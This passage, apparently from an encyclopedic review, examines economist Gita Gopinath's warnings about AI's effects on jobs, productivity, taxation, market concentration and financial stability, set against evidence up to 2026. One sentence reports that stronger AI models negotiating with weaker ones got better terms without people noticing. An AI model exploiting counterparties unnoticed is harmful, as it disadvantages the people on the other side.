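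Some evidence suggests that AI is responsible. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's model Claude mainly to automate tasks, and did not appear in the same way where they use it mainly to assist their own work. It also continued long after interest rates had peaked. But critics cited in Fortune (2026) offer other explanations, including interest rates, excessive hiring by technology companies and remote work. The Stanford researchers tested these, and the gap remained when they excluded technology firms or adjusted for remote work. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also made almost no difference, but their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not suit office jobs.

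Education is a more serious problem. Without adjustments, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the relative fall was 9 points. They argue, reasonably, that AI may replace the kind of knowledge people acquire through formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. But something else, such as the pandemic's disruption of their studies, may have reduced young graduates' employment, and the payroll data cannot separate that from the effect of AI.

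The pandemic also complicates the timing. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020, and the relative position of their young workers rose about 13 points above its 2018–19 level. It has since fallen by about 30 points. About 13 of those points only reversed the earlier rise, which leaves about 17 to explain.

The 19 per cent figure may not hold nationally, because ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average firm and have more people in exposed occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* compares the payroll records with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the payroll data and 2 points in the survey, where the margin of error included zero. The gap has widened since 2024, so later surveys may show it more clearly.

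*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June, and it had risen no more among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates than among people in less exposed jobs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years.

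McCrory's evidence is strong evidence that mass displacement had not already begun. It is weaker for people trying to start a career, because statistics on unemployment by occupation generally classify people by their last job, so those who have never had a job are not listed under any occupation. A graduate who takes a job in a less exposed field or stays at university is not unemployed. McCrory and the Stanford researchers can therefore both be right.

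AI might have a substantial effect and still barely change the national unemployment rate. Goldman Sachs estimates that each extra percentage point of productivity growth from labour-saving technology typically raises unemployment by 0.3 points, and that the increase tends to disappear after two years. At that rate, the full productivity boost in the bank's 2023 forecast would raise unemployment by less than half a point.

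The Stanford researchers found only small differences in base pay between more and less exposed occupations, which gives no clear support so far to Gopinath's suggestion about high wages. But their figures exclude bonuses and shares, which make up much of the income in some of the best-paid exposed jobs. Wages can also be slow to adjust.

### Productivity and labour's share of income

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter, near the bottom of the range of annual growth rates over the previous two years. That is close to the average since 1947, which MIT gives as about 2 per cent, and somewhat faster than the 1.5 per cent that Goldman Sachs treated as the recent norm in 2023. AI may have contributed to the faster growth, but its effect cannot be separated from those of other investment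 and the business cycle using one figure for the whole economy.

The release does not show which forecaster is right. The boost that Goldman Sachs forecast would, at its full size, have raised growth to about 3 per cent, but the bank did not expect that so soon. Acemoglu's estimate is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, which would be almost impossible to detect in these statistics.

Labour's share of income bears more directly on Gopinath's concern that the winners might not compensate the losers. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. That put 2026 on course to be the first year below 50 per cent since records began in 1929. The share falls whenever profits and other income from capital grow faster than pay, whatever the cause, so the fall is consistent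 with automation but is not good evidence of it.

Research described in ProMarket comes a little closer to showing a link with AI by comparing industries within US states. By 2024, an industry that was one standard deviation more exposed to AI had about 10 per cent higher output, 3.9 per cent higher employment and a 4.8 per cent higher wage bill. The higher employment is better news than Acemoglu's objection would suggest. But output grew about twice as much as the wage bill, so unless prices fell, workers in those industries received a smaller share of what they produced. The effects began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The researchers attribute this to earlier AI tools for businesses, such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but the pandemic had also favoured office work that people could do from home, much of which is highly exposed to AI.

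## Its policy proposals, the press coverage and the 2024 Geneva speech

Gopinath made her proposals before most of this evidence existed, and she did not think governments should wait for it. She wanted them to regulate AI systems and prepare for their possible effects on workers. She named goals more often than laws, so her later writing is the best guide to how some of the proposals would work.

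### Rules for AI systems

The exception was the European Union's AI Act, still a draft in June 2023, which she called "an encouraging start" in the text printed by Millennium Post. The Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. It bans the worst, such as "social scoring", in which a government ranks people by how well they conform. Gopinath said systems at the next level would remain legal but face tight requirements for transparency and human oversight. A hospital's diagnostic software could therefore face stricter rules than a shop's chatbot. This approach is difficult because officials have to decide in advance which uses are dangerous, and people can use a general model like the one behind ChatGPT for almost anything.

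The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its ban on social scoring took effect in February 2025. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. These requirements are the part of the Act closest to Gopinath's argument, because she wanted regulation largely to stop people from depending too heavily on the judgement of machines.

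She also favoured rules to protect privacy and limit misinformation, but did not say who would decide what counts as false. The same amendment contains one narrow rule of this kind. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned apps that use AI to make fake nude images of people, according to the European Commission. Such a rule is fairly easy to write because the harm does not depend on anyone's political opinions, but a general rule against false claims would be much harder.

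Finally, she wanted the rules to be global, because AI operates across borders. In *Harnessing AI for Global Good* (Gopinath, 2023), an essay for the IMF's magazine that December, she suggested a shared framework like the Paris Agreement on climate change and an expert body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science for governments. She warned that if each bloc set its own standards, the benefits of AI would spread more slowly and rivalries would grow.

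The United Nations General Assembly moved some way towards the expert body in August 2025, when it created an international scientific panel on AI, but the panel can only assess evidence, not make rules. Common rules seem no closer. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which Gopinath had cited in the essay as a sign of progress.

### Workers, schools and taxes

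Gopinath proposed "nimble social safety nets" for workers who lost their jobs, and policies to keep them in the labour market. She explained why in a Financial Times interview reprinted by the NZ Herald. Economists had assumed, she said, that people laid off from car production lines would find better work in other industries, which she called "a very bad assumption to make". She thought the failure to match them with productive work had contributed to the backlash against globalisation.

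The Geneva speech of May 2024, which the IMF published in full, is more specific. Gopinath recommended more generous unemployment insurance, arguing that people who can afford to search longer may find a job that suits them and lose less pay. She also wanted workers to keep their entitlements when they changed jobs, and suggested that countries consider wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a new job pays less than the old one.

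In the lecture, Gopinath called for teaching young people to operate the new technology and for continuing to train people already in work. She expected demand for scientists and engineers to rise, but also thought a liberal arts education might become more valuable because it teaches people to draw on several disciplines. In Geneva she pointed to Singapore, which gives all adults grants for training throughout their working lives. But training at work would do little for young people whom firms have not hired, and the payroll records suggest that they are having the most difficulty.

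Gopinath asked only that tax systems not favour "indiscriminate substitution of labor"; she did not propose a tax on robots. In Geneva she cited IMF research on the tax that firms pay on the return from additional investment. In several places, including the United States, Germany and Singapore, the rate was lower for software and equipment that tends to replace workers than for those that tend to assist them. If two programs would earn a firm the same return before tax, but the one that replaces a clerk is taxed less than the one that helps the clerk, the firm will prefer the first although it is no more productive. Gopinath accepted that such a bias could be justified if automation brought society large enough benefits, but doubted that it did. She said she was not calling for a special tax on AI.

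Some economists have since gone further. Anthropic's Peter McCrory discussed a "token tax" at the Harvard Kennedy School in September 2026, according to Zhao Ying (赵颖, 2026), in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, a report on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process and that AI companies bill for. McCrory compared the tax to a carbon or tobacco tax, as a way to discourage excessive adoption. He raised the idea even though his own employer would presumably have to pay. But a token tax would be less targeted than Gopinath's proposal, because it would fall equally on firms that used models to help their staff and firms that used them to replace staff.

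McCrory also pointed out that the United States and many other countries raise much of their revenue by taxing labour, which becomes a problem if labour's share of income falls. The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026) reports that Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, gave a similar warning in October. This is awkward for Gopinath's programme as a whole, because governments would need to spend more on unemployment benefits while the wages they tax were shrinking, and Gopinath does not say in the lecture where the money would come from.

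### Market concentration

Gopinath offered no specific remedy for the concentration she described, such as breaking up companies, making them share data or computing power, or changing competition law. In the Financial Times interview she said that nobody should want "supersized companies" whose data and computing power gave them an unfair advantage, and urged policymakers to be vigilant. Her December 2023 essay came a little closer to a remedy. In it she recommended public funding for AI research, noting that industry had produced 32 significant machine-learning models in 2022 and universities only three. She also called for institutions like the IMF to promote the free flow of processors and data between countries. These measures would help newcomers but do little about a company that already dominated its market.

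In chips, that company is still Nvidia. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, with net income of $65.3 billion. A company that keeps 56% of its revenue as profit probably faces little pressure on its prices. The Chinese company Huawei makes a rival chip, which the AI developer DeepSeek says already handles a substantial part of the traffic for one of its models. But Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and the research group Epoch AI found that Huawei's best chips are less energy-efficient.

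The market for models has opened up much more, and companies can now download capable models and run them on computers of their choice. According to The Record, a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees found in November 2026 that American firms, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting downloadable Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and good. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo, a downloadable model that Amazon released in December, passed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. Gopinath's remark about a handful of corporations is still roughly true of the very best models, but many businesses do not need them.

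It could matter more if models start bargaining with one another. McCrory said that when Anthropic had stronger models negotiate with weaker ones, the stronger models systematically got better terms, and people did not notice the imbalance. In such a market, a firm with a slightly inferior model could lose money on every deal. Anyone who uses downloadable models also still depends on the chip market, because the models need processors to run.

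### What the newspapers reported

Several reports quoted lines that Gopinath did not say in the lecture. The Financial Times published an interview with her by Colby Smith on the same day. In it, she said that uncertainty did not give governments "the luxury of time", and that they should prepare for "probably substantial disruptions in labor markets". The newspaper distinguished the interview from the lecture, noting that she delivered the speech later on Monday. NDTV's *IMF's Gita Gopinath Warns AI Risks "Substantial Disruptions" In Jobs Markets* (2023) drew entirely on the interview. Prakash's article in Fortune attributed its quotations correctly, but it alternated between the interview and the lecture under a headline taken from the interview, so a reader could easily think that all of them came from Glasgow. Confusing the two does not greatly distort her position, because the Spanish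 site Crónica Económica, which covered the lecture itself, reported that she said there too that time was of the essence.

Fortune made a more serious error about job polarisation. Prakash presented "a widening gap between high- and low-paying jobs" as part of Gopinath's warning about AI. In the lecture, Gopinath said that earlier automation had opened that gap and that AI might narrow it. Crónica Económica reported this correctly. Gopinath moved some way towards Fortune's version within six months. In her December essay, she cited an IMF working paper and concluded that the effect in advanced economies "could be more polarized", because AI would affect a large share of workers but only a fraction would gain the full benefit. She was describing a split between workers who gain from AI and those it displaces, rather than the loss of middle-paying jobs.

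Economists have said very little in direct response to the lecture. Neither Suh nor the Deccan Herald article tests its claims about work or growth. This does not mean economists agree with it. The lecture marked an anniversary and relied on other people's studies, so specialists probably had more reason to dispute those studies than the lecture.

### The Geneva speech

Gopinath's next major statement on AI, her speech at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, got a little more attention. In Glasgow she had wanted governments to act early mainly because the technology was moving fast. In Geneva she gave the better reason that much of the harm might stay hidden until a recession and then arrive all at once.

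Gopinath argued that in good years firms have the profits to invest in automation and still keep workers whose contribution has declined. In a recession they let those workers go to cut costs and do not hire them back. She cited research by Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu showing that since the mid-1980s nearly 90 per cent of automation-related job losses in the United States had occurred in the first year of a recession. She expected AI to threaten more jobs than earlier automation had, including skilled office work. She put the share of jobs at risk of replacement at 30 per cent in advanced economies, 20 per cent in emerging markets and 18 per cent in low-income countries.

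The pattern is striking, but it comes from only four US recessions, and most of the jobs lost were routine. Firms may treat analysts differently from assembly workers. The recent fall in hiring of young people in exposed occupations also happened while the economy was growing, so if AI caused it, some of the adjustment is happening without a recession.

Mass unemployment would hurt lenders, because people without wages struggle to repay their debts. Gopinath thought AI could then make matters worse in financial markets, where firms were replacing older trading algorithms with models that learn for themselves. Her fire-sale spiral begins with a downturn unlike anything in the models' training data. AI tends to perform poorly on unfamiliar events, so the models become too cautious and all move money into safe assets at about the same time. Their selling drives down the prices of everything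 else, which makes their decision to avoid those assets look correct. They then sell still more, as Ma (2024) summarises in *IMF official delivers stark warning on AI’s potential*. Prices fall again, and the trouble spreads to other markets. Even experts may be unable to tell why the models are selling, which makes it hard to know how to stop them.

The spiral depends on the models making the same mistake at the same time. If one fund panics, others can buy what it sells at a discount and the price recovers, but if nearly all of them panic, few buyers are left. Gopinath had made this point in December 2023, when she wrote that reliance on only a few AI models "could put herd mentality on steroids". Market concentration is therefore a financial risk as well as a matter of fair competition. The spread of downloadable models might reduce that risk, though models from different companies could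 still fail together if they were trained on similar data.

Supply chains could suffer from a similar weakness. A manufacturer that relies on AI to decide how much to produce might cut output too far when demand drops, then order too much when it recovers, because the model learned from years when demand changed more slowly. Gopinath feared that many such errors would cause shortages of critical goods. This was the least developed part of the speech, and she supported it mainly by recalling how costly the pandemic's disruptions had been.

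Gopinath's first two recommendations were the tax reform and the help for workers already described. Her third was that financial regulators should learn enough about AI to supervise it, and that financial firms should disclose how they use it, where their models come from and what would halt a wave of selling. She said companies in finance and elsewhere might also need to test their models against "events like no other" and keep people in charge of important decisions. She wanted governments to analyse a wide range of scenarios so that they would not be "flying blind" in the next recession. She stressed that she was describing "a significant risk, not making a prediction".

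Axios' *How AI could roil the next economic crisis* noted that US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen was expected to warn about "black box" models in finance that same week. Officials have since begun to produce the kind of scenarios Gopinath asked for. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) describes a speech in which Warsh set out scenarios ranging from widely shared gains to higher unemployment and falling share prices. He called them illustrations, not forecasts, and nothing suggests that he was responding to Gopinath.

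The United States has not had a recession since the Geneva speech, so her main claim remains untested. She pointed this out herself in November 2024, warning that a calm labour market "doesn't mean you won't see an abrupt shift in a recession" (quoted in Confino, 2024, *Recession could create an ‘abrupt shift’ in AI adoption*). This is a fair warning to policymakers, but it also means that good news before the next recession could not show that she was wrong.

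### From trading models to share prices

By late 2025 Gopinath was more worried about the price of AI companies' shares than about the use of AI in trading. In an essay for The Economist, reprinted by Ara (2025), she calculated that a crash on the scale of the dotcom collapse of 2000 would cost American households over $20 trillion, about 70 per cent of a year's US output, and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. She estimated that the resulting drop in consumer spending would reduce economic growth by about two percentage points, before counting any fall in investment.

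This essay drew a response from economists. *What If?*, a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, puts American households' holdings of shares and funds at about $51 trillion in mid-2025 and considers a fall of 26 per cent, a loss of roughly $13 trillion. On the same holdings, Gopinath's $20 trillion loss would require a fall of nearly 40 per cent. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on which part of the dotcom crash is used as the model, although either loss would be enormous.

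Such a crash could happen even if AI succeeds. In January 2026 Gopinath said on a World Economic Forum podcast (2026) that she expected the technology to be "great" but could not see how all the companies would earn enough to justify their valuations in such a "hyper competitive environment". In 2023 she had worried that a few companies would face too little competition. The two worries are compatible if Nvidia continues to dominate the chip market while model developers undercut one another, but they call for different policies.

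Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, describes how losses might spread. Large cloud-computing companies invest in AI developers, which use the money to buy computing capacity from the same companies. Much of the building is funded by debt, and over two years these companies' share of new investment-grade bonds rose from less than 1 per cent to 10 per cent. If the developers' revenue fell short of expectations, their investors, suppliers and lenders could lose money at the same time.

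Gopinath has become more openly uncertain about jobs and growth. On the podcast she said AI might add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, a range from about Acemoglu's estimate to Goldman Sachs's. She worried that growth without jobs could shrink the middle class and lead to unrest, but also mentioned young people who were using AI to start businesses sooner. In April she told GZERO Media (2026) that investment in AI had roughly offset the damage that tariffs did to the US economy. But spending on data centres raises output whether or not anyone uses them productively, and there was still no clear evidence across the economy that AI was behind the growth in productivity.

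Public debt, which came up in Gopinath's September 2026 interview for Conversations with Tyler, affects how easily governments can pay for the safety nets and training she proposed in Glasgow. Paying for them will be much easier if AI raises growth enough to ease the debt burden. If a crash or recession comes first, governments will need both while they are short of money.
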